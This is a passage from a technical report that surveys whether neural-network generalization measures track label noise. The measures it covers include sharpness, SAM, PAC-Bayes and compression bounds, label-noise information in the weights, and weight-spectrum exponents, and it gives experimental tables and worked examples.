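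The other two columns track the share of randomised labels less closely. Relative flatness rises by 40 percent in total and does not distinguish 80 percent from 100 percent randomised labels. The average change in loss at nearby weights peaks at 60 percent randomised labels and then falls.

For relative flatness, the changes from ordinary regularisation are far larger. These are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, averaged over ten seeds:

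| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75.1 |
| Cropped and rotated images | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Cropped and rotated images, with SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The gap shrinks as relative flatness goes up. Randomising every label raised that measure by 13, while adding SAM and altered images raised it by nearly 5,000 and improved test accuracy by 19 points. Ranking all these networks together by relative flatness would therefore rate the best one as far worse than a network trained on only random labels.

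Mason-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that good solutions can be sharp because they are complex. Incomplete fitting is a simpler factor that may account for part of it. The test accuracies and gaps in the table imply a training accuracy of about 100 percent without regularisation, 99 percent with the altered images, and 97.7 percent when SAM is added. The regularised networks therefore had more training loss left, and the Fisher–Rao norm rises with that loss. In an extreme case, with the radius ρ that sets SAM's strength at 0.5, the norm was 14.8 and the gap only 1.6 points, but test accuracy was 62.9 percent because the network classified only about 64.5 percent of its training images correctly. Separating complexity from incomplete fitting would require comparing the networks at the same training loss.

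Their explanation also lacks an independent definition of complexity. They say they do not yet have a formal one and that the causal relationship remains unresolved. Inferring a function's complexity from how hard it is to fit or how tight its boundaries look makes it difficult to design an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Their results do establish that a high value of these measures isn't enough to diagnose memorisation. They found that unregularised networks with flatter minima had smaller gaps, but that this pattern disappeared among networks trained with SAM and altered images.

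### A flattest network that memorises

A network at a flat minimum can also memorise. In 2023 theorists constructed networks that memorise their training data and are at least as flat as any other network that fits the data. A small example can be worked out with arithmetic alone.

Let each input x be a list of 99 numbers, each +1 or −1, and let its label be the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer, where each unit computes s = ReLU(u · x + b). The network multiplies each s by an output weight a and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error until the fit is exact.

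At an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian is twice the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to all the weights, averaged over the training examples. For one example, a unit that is switched on contributes s² for its output weight, 99a² for its 99 input weights, and a² for b. The total, s² + 100a², is at least 20|a·s|, because the difference is (s − 10|a|)². The products a·s add up to the label, which is +1 or −1, so the units together contribute at least 20 for each example. The trace is therefore at least 40 for any network that fits the data exactly.

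Now give each training example xᵢ a unit of its own:

s = ReLU( 3.16 × (xᵢ · x − 98) ).

The product xᵢ · x is 99 when x is the same example. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which lowers the product to 97 or less and switches the unit off. The unit outputs 3.16 on its own example, and an output weight of ±0.316 turns this into the right label. The unit contributes 10 + 10 = 20, so the trace is 40, the lowest possible value. On a new input every unit is off and the network outputs zero, which is no better than guessing.

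Four units are enough to get every possible input right. Each one responds to one combination of signs of the first two numbers, for example ReLU(3.16 × (x₁ + x₂ − 1)) when both are +1. Exactly one unit is on for every input, with the same values as before, so the trace is again 40. Since 40 is the minimum over all exact fits, the two networks also have the same trace when each is compared at its flattest rescaling. The one-unit-per-example network fits random labels as easily as true ones, again with a trace of 40.

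Matrix-normalised sharpness does separate the two networks. With 1,000 training examples and leaving out b, it is about 4,470 for the network that memorises and 43 for the one with four units. The curvature is identical, so the whole difference comes from the norms of the weights. This supports the view of Neyshabur and colleagues that sharpness has to be considered together with a norm.

The construction rules out a general guarantee that flat solutions generalize. However, SGD may not reach either network, so a test on trained networks can still find a correlation between flatness and generalization.

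### Why sharpness-aware training resists wrong labels

At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This is known to help when labels are noisy, but *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), beginning with linear models, traces the benefit to something other than the shape of the final minimum. The benefit may therefore not be evidence that flat minima avoid memorisation.

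Early in training, the correctly labelled examples push the weights in similar directions and dominate the updates, so their loss falls first. In ordinary gradient descent, an example's effect on the weights shrinks once the network fits it, so the mislabelled examples, which still have a high loss, begin to dominate. SAM gives extra weight to examples with a low loss, so the correctly labelled ones continue to influence the updates.

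The size of this effect is easy to compute for a two-class linear model if the perturbation is worked out separately for each example. The gradient from an example with margin m is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ). SAM's step lowers the margin by an amount that depends on ρ and the norm of the input. If that amount is 1, the scaling factor rises from 0.047 to 0.119 for a clean example that the model already fits with a margin of 3, and from 0.953 to 0.982 for a mislabelled example with a margin of −3. The mislabelled example's factor is therefore about 8 times the clean example's with SAM, compared with about 20 times without it.

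The reweighting in a linear model need not explain everything in a deep network such as a ResNet. However, the timing on CIFAR-10 is also evidence against flatness as the cause. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* plots the accuracy on clean and mislabelled training images over 200 epochs. SAM reached a higher accuracy than SGD on the clean images before the network began to fit the mislabelled ones, and this coincided with a higher peak in test accuracy. At that point the training loss on the wrong labels was still high, so the network had not reached any minimum of the training loss, flat or sharp.

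## Do PAC-Bayes, compression and information measures follow label noise?

The two hand-built networks at the end of the last section had equally flat minima, and only the size of their weights distinguished the one that had memorised its labels. PAC-Bayes theory combines flatness and weight size in one quantity and uses it to bound test error. Related measures include the number of bits needed to describe a network and the amount of information its weights contain about the training set. All of these should rise with label noise, because a network that stores many arbitrary labels takes more bits to describe.

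### Prior, posterior and divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from a probability distribution Q for every prediction. Researchers call Q the posterior and choose it after training, usually as Gaussian noise around the trained weights. Before looking at the training labels, they have to fix another distribution over weights, the prior P. The charge for complexity, the term C in the first section's bound, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

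KL(Q‖P) = average over weights w drawn from Q of ln( Q(w) / P(w) ).

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, explain the charge as the length of a message. A code matched to P needs log₂(1/P(h)) bits to name a particular network h. If any network drawn from Q will do, the message can be shorter, and its average length is the divergence. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

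The divergence is simple when both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. If P has its centre at zero and Q at the trained weights w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Dropping the training error from the bound leaves the usual surrogate, which Zhang and Louis write as

surrogate = √( ( ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10 ) / n ).

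Here n is the number of training images, and σ is the most noise the weights can take before training accuracy falls by a set amount. With ‖w‖ = 100, σ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the first term is 1,000,000 and the surrogate is about 10. As a bound, this would allow a gap of 1,000 percentage points, so people use the surrogate only to compare networks. If wrong labels lead training to a sharper minimum, σ falls and the surrogate rises, roughly doubling each time σ halves.

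### A bound fitted to each network

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy searched for the Q that made the bound smallest. They gave each weight its own noise level, let the centre of Q move away from the trained weights, and centred the prior on the random starting weights. For their main comparison, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units on 55,000 MNIST images in two classes (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9), once with the true labels and once with coin-flip labels.

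| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs of SGD before the search | 20 | 120 |
| Training error of the randomised network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error of the randomised network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the test error | 16.1% | 135.2% |

Random labels made the divergence 39 times as large. Moving to a deeper network with five times as many weights raised the divergence on true labels by only two thirds.

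The random-label bound is much worse than it has to be. Coin-flip labels for 55,000 images contain 55,000 × ln 2, or about 38,000 nats, of information. The search found a randomised network with a divergence more than five times that large, and the network still got 11 percent of the labels wrong. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the search should ideally have ended with a training error of nearly 50 percent and a divergence of nearly zero. The bound would then have been close to the chance rate. The experiment covers only true labels and fully random labels, with a single random-label network, so it doesn't establish that the bound rises steadily as label noise increases.

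### The surrogate at different learning rates

Zhang and Louis computed the surrogate in their label sweeps, using 10,000 training images. These are the sweeps in which the path norm's trend reversed with the learning rate.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Surrogate as label corruption rises |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.01 | Rises steadily from about 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Adam | 0.001 | Shallow U-shape around 8 |
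| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Nearly flat, at 12 to 13 |

With Adam at 0.01 alone, the surrogate appears to follow label noise. This agrees with the 2022 comparison of ten measures, in which a PAC-Bayes measure ranked the noise levels best. But going from clean to corrupted labels changed the surrogate by only about 1.1, while switching from Adam to SGD changed it by about 8. If networks from both optimizers were compared, an SGD network trained on clean labels would look far worse than an Adam network trained on the most corrupted ones. A variant that measures the weights' distance from their starting values instead of from zero has a similar problem, rising steeply with corruption under Adam but only mildly under SGD.

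The surrogate also fails to separate easy datasets from hard ones. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The test errors on the three datasets were far apart and fell at different rates, but the surrogate's curves were nearly identical with both Adam and SGD.

They also measured how much the surrogate varies between networks with test errors within one point of each other. It typically differed by a factor of about 1.7, but by only about 1.09 for a variant that scales the noise to the size of each weight. This is an improvement, but stability alone doesn't show that a measure responds to labels, since the number of weights is perfectly stable and doesn't respond to them at all.

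Dziugaite and Roy's divergence changed a lot with random labels, but the surrogate barely changes under SGD. One possible reason is that the surrogate uses a single noise level, which the most sensitive weights determine, while their search could give the less important weights much more noise. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in architecture, dataset and optimizer.

### Compressing the network

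The divergence can also be bounded using a network's file size instead of Gaussian noise. If a code fixed in advance describes a network in b bits, a prior that gives each network a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ makes the divergence at most b × ln 2, plus a small term for the length of the file. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights. They kept 1.5 percent of the weights and rounded each to one of 16 values. After an adjustment for the noise the weights could tolerate, the network's effective size was 6.23 KiB, or about 0.59 nats per training image, and the bound on its MNIST test error was 46 percent. For a larger network on ImageNet, the bound was 96.5 percent, slightly better than the 99.9 percent error of guessing among a thousand classes.

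Zhou and colleagues tested how far networks trained on corrupted labels can be compressed, though they did not compute a bound for them. They trained a 56-layer residual network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images at several levels of label randomisation, and it reached 100 percent training accuracy every time. Then they set a growing share of the weights to zero. They could remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random. A compression measure that stopped at half the weights would therefore have given all these networks the same value.

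They also proved that no code can compress overfitting networks well on average. If a network makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, its answers contain information about which images it was trained on. The network must therefore have stored something about those images, which takes bits.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained much smaller files by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as

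weights = starting weights + P × v,

where v is a list of d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. They then rounded the entries of v to a few learned values and used a code that spends fewer bits on the common ones. A larger d fits the training set better but costs more bits, so they chose the d that gave the smallest bound and paid a few extra bits for the choice. The best MNIST model took 0.38 KB, with a bound of 11.6 percent. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 58.2 percent.

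With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100 percent for every d, for both a convolutional network and a fully connected one with about 500,000 weights each. When d was small, the networks could not fit the labels. When d was large enough for them to do so, the compressed network was larger than the training data. Lotfi and colleagues also shuffled the pixels and kept the labels. This made the convolutional network much harder to compress and raised its bound above that of the fully connected network, which pixel shuffling did not affect. A sound measure should give both results, but the label test has only two noise levels and doesn't cover the range from 10 to 50 percent. The bound also can't rank two badly corrupted datasets if it is 100 percent for both.

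Zhang and Louis measured both parts of this kind of bound, the compressed network's training error and the divergence, as the training set grew. The training error was large and rose until it tracked the test error, while the divergence stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network fits its training data badly, and that the bound may describe the quality of the compression scheme better than it explains the original network.

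Their criticism of the training-error term is stronger than their criticism of the flat divergence. They kept d fixed, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose d separately for each dataset. At a fixed d, the file size is roughly d times the bits per entry, so it can't change much. The sweep also varied the number of images rather than the share of wrong labels, so it isn't evidence that the complexity term is unaffected by label noise.

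At a fixed d, label noise would seem to raise the bound through the training error, because a compressed network that cannot fit the wrong labels would misclassify those images. The higher bound would be correct for the compressed network, but the original network has fitted the wrong labels and may predict quite differently on new images. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a compressed network's performance can be used to bound that of the original.

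### The chance that random weights fit the labels

Another PAC-Bayes bound avoids describing the weights and looks only at the functions they produce. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, and Valle-Pérez and Louis developed it further in 2020. Set a network's weights at random, without any training, and check whether it happens to label every training image correctly. The probability that it does is the marginal likelihood, P(S), where S is the training set. For two classes, the bound as Zhang and Louis state it is

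−ln(1 − test error) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1).

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and at least 1 − γ over a function drawn from those that fit the training set, in proportion to its prior probability. The single-function bound in the third section included the term ln(1/P(h)). Here the term is smaller because it uses the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set.

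A case with three training images shows why the labels matter. There are eight ways to give them two labels. Suppose random networks produce each of the two labellings that are all alike 30 percent of the time, and each of the six mixed labellings 6.7 percent of the time. The negative log probability is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, for labels that are all alike and 2.7 nats for mixed labels. If coin flips choose the labels, the average is 2.3 nats, which is more than 3 × ln 2, or 2.1.

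As in the third section's counting argument, the probabilities of a random network producing each labelling add up to 1, so making some labellings more likely makes others less likely. For coin-flip labels, the average of −ln(probability) is at least n × ln 2 for any architecture, and it reaches that minimum when all 2ⁿ labellings are equally likely. The value for real labels can be much lower if random networks tend to produce the kind of pattern those labels follow. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this is usual, because random weights should produce simple functions exponentially more often than complicated ones.

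With 10,000 training images in two classes and δ and γ both at 0.01, the three small terms add up to 9.2 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 18.4 nats. For coin-flip labels, the label term averages at least 6,931 nats, so the right-hand side is 6,950/9,999, or 0.695. The error bound is then 1 − e^(−0.695), or 0.50, which matches the chance rate. If the label term were instead 1,000 nats, a figure invented for illustration, the right-hand side would be 0.102 and the error bound would be 0.097, or just under 10 percent.

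When labels are only partly corrupted, each flipped independently with probability η, encoding the flips alone still takes at least n × (−η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η)) nats on average. The table gives this minimum for the same 10,000 images, along with the error that a network reproducing the noise makes on freshly corrupted test labels.

| Wrong labels | Minimum average cost (nats) | Bound at that cost | Error of a network that reproduces the noise |
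|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,251 | 28% | 18% |
| 20% | 5,004 | 39% | 32% |
| 30% | 6,109 | 46% | 42% |
| 50% | 6,931 | 50% | 50% |

The minimum rises with the noise for every architecture, so this bound will very likely pass a label sweep. A low value on clean labels is harder to achieve and depends on how well the architecture's inductive bias matches the data.

In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the bound rose smoothly with label corruption for ResNet-50 on two-class Fashion-MNIST. The bound also correctly ordered two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then compared the bound with the surrogate on 10,000 MNIST images with rearranged pixels, using ResNet-50 trained by SGD.

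| Pixels | Test error | Surrogate | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 15.4 | 10.1% |
| Same rearrangement for all images | 6.0% | 13.5 | 17.0% |
| Independent rearrangements | 46.0% | 13.8 | 50.4% |

The surrogate was lower on images with almost no usable pattern than on the original digits, including with Adam, where it fell from 4.5 to 4.2. The marginal-likelihood bound followed the test error and stayed above it.

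### What the marginal-likelihood bound leaves out

A probability like e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting successes, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use an approximation. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the outputs of random networks on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. The architecture determines its covariances, and P(S) can be estimated from them. The estimate describes the infinitely wide network, which may predict worse than a real one and can't capture feature learning, the way a network of ordinary width adapts its hidden layers to the data during training.

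The bound also applies to a random function that fits the training set, not to the network that SGD finds. To extend it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks almost uniformly among the weights with zero training error. The calculation doesn't include the optimizer, learning rate or length of training. Valle-Pérez and Louis say their bound doesn't address one of their own seven requirements for a theory of generalization.

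This matters more for a generalization measure than for a theory of architectures. The first section described a network that fitted correct labels but whose accuracy on new images fell toward chance because of a training penalty. The marginal-likelihood bound would give that network the same low value as a normally trained one, because both have the same architecture and training set. The bound is computed without the trained network, so it doesn't meet the definition of a generalization measure at the start of this report. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a reference for testing other measures.

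### Information stored in the weights

A network that reproduces a label no pattern predicts must have stored that label. Researchers have tried to measure this storage directly. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) describes defining the information in weights as an open challenge, and cites an earlier finding that the description length of the weights grows when the training labels are noisy.

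Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, define label-noise information as

I(w; y | x),

the mutual information between the weights w and the training labels y, given the images x. It is the average number of bits by which seeing the weights reduces one's uncertainty about the labels, for someone who already has the images and knows how the labels arose. If every label follows from its image, it is zero. With ten classes and a share η of the labels changed to a random wrong class, each label holds

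−η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) + η log₂ 9

bits that the image can't supply. This comes to 1.36 bits at 20 percent wrong labels, 2.24 at 40 percent and 3.26 at 80 percent. It peaks at 3.32 at 90 percent and falls to 3.17 when every label is wrong, which fits with the earlier finding that all-wrong labels are easier to learn.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that a network can't fit noisy labels without storing information about the noise in its weights. On MNIST with 80 percent wrong labels, any training method whose weights hold none of this information has a training error of at least 80 percent on average. If the weights hold one bit of it per image, the minimum is 40.5 percent. A method that always reaches zero training error must store all 3.26 bits per image.

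For networks that fit every training label, label-noise information follows the noise exactly, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The two idealised networks in the third section that fit every training label hold the same amount of this information, although one predicts the true class of every new image and the other reproduces the noise.

The information in the weights also appears in a bound on the average generalization gap, which for error rates is √( I(w; S)/(2n) ). I(w; S) is the information the weights hold about the whole training set, including the images, so it is at least as large as the label-noise information. When a network fits noisy labels, the label-noise information grows in proportion to n, so more data can't shrink the bound to zero. At 20 percent wrong labels, the bound is at least 69 percentage points for any n, about twice the gap of a network that reproduces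 the noise.

Computing I(w; y | x) for a real network is very hard, because it depends on all the weights that training could have produced. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead limited it during training. They trained an additional network to predict the weight updates without seeing the labels, and used its predictions to limit the label information that reached the classifier. On MNIST with 80 percent wrong labels, training accuracy stayed near 20 percent, the share of correct labels, and the classifier did well on clean images. With dropout or weight decay alone, training accuracy soon passed 20 percent and accuracy on clean images was lower.

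Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, estimated I(w; S) for individual networks. They assumed that the prior and the posterior are Gaussian with proportional spreads, which leads to

estimate = n × average over training batches of (Δw · g)².

Δw is the change in the weights from a reference point, g is the gradient of the loss on a batch, and the dot denotes their inner product. For a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, the estimate rose with the share of noisy labels, while test accuracy fell sharply and training accuracy changed little.

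In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used only random labels and varied the number of images. As the dataset grew, test accuracy stayed at 10 percent and training accuracy fell, so the gap between them shrank. The plot's caption agrees, and describes a falling estimate as well, but the main text describes a growing gap that the estimate captured.

The formula closely resembles the Fisher–Rao norm of the last section, but uses the change in the weights instead of the weights. It therefore shares the weakness of going to zero with the training loss, even though the weights must still hold several bits for each random label. Networks trained on noisy labels may simply have more loss left when training stops, which would raise the estimate.

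## Do weight spectra and hidden layers give label noise away?

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute the eigenvalues of its weight matrices without data or gradients. In Loftus's MNIST experiments, one number computed from these eigenvalues tracked test accuracy almost perfectly as label noise increased, but it predicted very little when the labels were correct and the training settings varied.

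### The eigenvalues of a random matrix

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m at least as large as n. The matrix WᵀW/m has n eigenvalues, and each one measures how strongly the layer acts along one direction. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with some variance σ². In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how the eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind are distributed. Nearly all of them lie between

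λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(n/m))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(n/m))².

For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 512 units, n/m is 0.65 and the eigenvalues of random weights run from 0.04σ² to λ₊ = 3.27σ². Random weights almost never produce an outlier, which is an eigenvalue above λ₊. If training changes the weights along a single direction, an outlier appears only when the strength of the change exceeds σ²√(n/m). Weaker changes stay hidden among the random eigenvalues.

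Loftus computed the share of eigenvalues that are outliers, taking σ² from the untrained layer, and two measures of the spectrum's shape. The effective rank describes how evenly the eigenvalues share their total. If pᵢ is the share of eigenvalue i, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / n.

Four equal eigenvalues give 1, while eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.64.

The tail index α uses only the largest 10 percent of the eigenvalues. With k eigenvalues above a cut-off λ₀, the usual formula, called the Hill estimator, is

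α = k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀).

Three eigenvalues at 2, 4 and 8 times the cut-off give α = 0.72, and three at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 times the cut-off give α = 3.0. A low α means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

### Why memorising uses many directions

These are Loftus's values for the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network, after training to above 99 percent training accuracy:

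| | Untrained | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

With real labels, 33 of the 512 eigenvalues were outliers. With shuffled labels, 389 were.

Each training image changes a layer's weights along a single direction. Suppose ten images each make a change of strength 1. If the changes all have the same direction, they add up to one change of strength 10, which has an eigenvalue of 100 because eigenvalues grow with the square of the strength. If the directions are unrelated, the result is ten eigenvalues of 1. Correctly labelled 3s change the weights in similar directions, so a network can separate ten digits with a few strong directions. Images with random labels have no common pattern, so they change the weights in different directions, which together fill most of the directions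 the layer has. The largest eigenvalues are then numerous and similar in size, which makes the tail lighter and the index higher. Loftus conjectures that the index always rises with the share of random labels, but only sketches a proof.

The table only partly fits this account. Doubling every weight quadruples the eigenvalues, but the outlier threshold is set from the untrained layer and doesn't change, so some of the 76 percent may come from overall growth of the weights. The effective rank and the tail index don't depend on the overall scale of the weights. But the effective rank was lower with shuffled labels, although a network that uses more directions should have a higher one.

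A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved more as expected. In its first fully connected layer, training on real labels reduced the effective rank from 0.985 to 0.691, while training on shuffled labels reduced it only to 0.933. The tail index was 2.1 with real labels and 6.1 with shuffled ones. The result therefore depends on the layer. Loftus also tried a statistic from physics that describes the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, but it was 0.53 for untrained, generalizing and memorising networks alike.

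### Twenty-one noise levels and 180 settings

Loftus then trained the MNIST network at 21 corruption levels, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, with three seeds at each level. Loftus drew the replacement labels from all ten classes and kept the test labels clean. To score a measure, Loftus fitted a straight line between the measure and test accuracy on 20 of the levels, predicted the accuracy at the remaining level, and repeated this for every level. The score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when they are worse than always guessing the average accuracy.

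In a second experiment, all the labels were correct. Loftus trained 180 configurations, again with three seeds each, covering every combination of four widths, three depths, three learning rates and five strengths of weight decay.

| Measure | R², 21 noise levels | R², 180 settings with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index, one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank, same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
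| Frobenius norm of the best layer | 0.149 | – |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

Loftus attributes the collapse to networks trained on clean labels all learning the same few directions. On this account, changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly changes the size of the weights, which norms capture better than the shape of the spectrum does. The networks were also hard to tell apart because their test accuracies all lay between 91.1 and 98.6 percent. That narrow range can't be the whole reason, because the measures also failed on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 78.8 percent. The estimate may have been poor in the narrowest networks, whose layers had 64 units, because the top tenth of 64 eigenvalues is only about six.

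The score of 0.984 also has limits. All 63 networks in the noise experiment used the same architecture, optimizer and learning rate, and the path norm's trend with corruption reversed when Zhang and Louis changed the learning rate. The straight-line fit lowers the score of any measure that follows a curve, even if it ranks all the corruption levels correctly, so the norms might have scored better under Kendall's tau.

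Choosing the layer is also difficult. Loftus's rule is to use the bottleneck, the layer that compresses its input most while still having at least 50 or so eigenvalues. In the MNIST network two layers halve their input, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. Loftus used the one that connects 512 units to 256, which had predicted best in earlier runs with six noise levels. In a ResNet-18, the best predictor in the six-level runs was the effective rank of a convolution halfway through the network. For a new architecture, one would have to find out which layer and which measure to use.

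Loftus also turned the tail index into a noise detector by calibrating it on a few known noise levels. On CIFAR-10 relabelled by people, the detector estimated the noise with an error of 3 percent when about 9 percent of the labels were wrong. When about 40 percent were wrong, it underestimated the noise by 9 percent, probably because people confuse particular classes while the calibration noise was uniform. Calibration requires a clean dataset to corrupt, which someone with a suspect dataset may not have.

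### Rank and alignment in other networks

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) compared true and random labels in a fully connected network, a VGG network and an LSTM, a type of network for sequences such as speech. The learning rate was constant so that its schedule could not affect the comparison. In all three networks, the middle layers had a higher effective rank with random labels than with true ones. This matches the result for Loftus's convolutional network but not the result for the first layer of the MNIST network. The definitions of effective rank differ as well as the layers, because Yunis uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones less influence.

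Yunis also measured alignment, meaning how closely the main output directions of one layer match the main input directions of the next. With true labels, alignment appeared in the middle layers and persisted, but with random labels it appeared and then faded. A measure based on alignment would therefore depend on when training stops. The effect was weaker in the VGG network, and the LSTM did not fit its random labels completely.

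Effective rank also depends strongly on weight decay. In Yunis's experiments on images, speech and text, stronger weight decay produced lower-rank weights, and networks with very strong decay still generalized until the rank became too low for the task. Low rank can therefore come from either clean labels or strong weight decay, so comparisons need to hold the decay fixed.

### Does an exponent below 2 signal memorisation?

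Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed grading networks by the tail of their spectrum. In their theory, training takes a layer through six phases, listed in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). The spectrum starts out random, then outliers appear and the random part begins to decay, and a heavy tail takes over. In the last phase the layer loses most of its information. Martin's software, WeightWatcher, summarises the tail by an exponent that is also called alpha. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin write that a layer with an exponent above 5 or 6 is still close to random, 2 is ideal, and an exponent below 2 indicates overfitting. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical work on WeightWatcher, also treats layers below 2 as atypical.

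This seems to contradict Loftus, whose memorising networks had the higher index. But Loftus treats the two exponents as the same quantity, and they are defined differently. WeightWatcher fits the density of the eigenvalues, which falls as λ^(−α). The Hill estimator normally fits the share of eigenvalues above λ, which falls as λ^(−(α−1)), so its result is lower by 1. For example, if the density falls as λ⁻³, α is 3, but the share above λ falls as λ⁻², so the Hill index is 2.

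Adding 1 to Loftus's first-layer values gives exponents of about 3.1 for real labels and 4.5 for shuffled ones. Both are in WeightWatcher's normal range of 2 to 6, where a lower exponent is supposed to be better, so the lower value for real labels is in the expected direction. The conversion is rough because WeightWatcher uses the best-fitting cut-off, while Loftus always uses the top 10 percent. For one typical network, moving Loftus's cut-off from the top 30 to the top 5 percent changed the index from 1.47 to 1.87.

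Prakash and Martin found that a network can generalize badly at either end of the scale. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but generalizes only much later. They trained a small fully connected network on a subset of MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay.

| Training steps | State of the network | Average exponent |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | Fits the training set, low test accuracy | 4.0 |
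| About 1,000,000 | Highest test accuracy | 2.9 |
| About 10,000,000 | Test accuracy has fallen to about 50 percent | 1.1 |

Loftus's shuffled-label networks resemble the first row, where the network has stored examples without finding much of their common structure. The rule about values below 2 describes the last row, which came from training far longer than usual. Neither a low nor a high exponent alone shows that a network generalizes well, and because the best value lies in the middle, sorting networks by exponent can't rank them correctly.

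Prakash and Martin rely more on the eigenvalues that still lie far above λ₊ after they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling should leave a purely random spectrum, so these eigenvalues indicate that some individual weights have become extremely large. Their number grew as test accuracy collapsed.

### Resetting a layer

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that the exponent is unrelated to performance. Like the rescaling argument against sharpness, their method changes the measure while leaving the network's predictions nearly unchanged. They trained 100 fully connected networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, with an average test accuracy of 96.8 percent. Every layer had an average exponent between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the recommended range.

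They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and the reset networks made the same prediction as the originals on more than 96 percent of test images. But the exponents of the reset layers varied widely and were mostly above 6. Replacing a layer with freshly drawn random weights instead reduced accuracy to chance, yet the exponents were distributed much as before. Across layers, Kendall's tau between the exponents under the two treatments averaged −0.035, so the exponent didn't distinguish harmless replacements from harmful ones.

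The result was similar in larger networks. When Mason-Williams and colleagues randomised single layers of two ImageNet classifiers and two GPT-2 language models, tau between the layer's exponent and performance ranged from −0.09 to 0.004. In the image classifier ViT, many randomised layers had exponents far outside the recommended range while accuracy stayed close to the original.

Averaging the exponent over all the layers didn't make it a reliable measure of generalization. They trained networks while holding every layer's spectrum fixed, at exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no meaningful difference in test accuracy. Accuracy in the last group was about 90 percent, lower than with ordinary training, and they attribute the gap to the fixed spectrum. When they let the spectrum change during training but varied its starting exponent, the final exponent depended on the starting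 one. Networks that started between 1 and 3 failed to generalize, so the exponent did matter in that experiment.

These experiments changed the weights and kept the labels correct. SGD would not produce a layer that was reset after training, just as it would not produce the networks with chosen margins in the fourth section. A tail index could therefore still track label noise across networks trained in the same way, as Loftus observed. But the findings rule out a universal threshold, and they imply that a noise detector needs recalibrating whenever the starting weights come from a different distribution.

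### Counting dimensions
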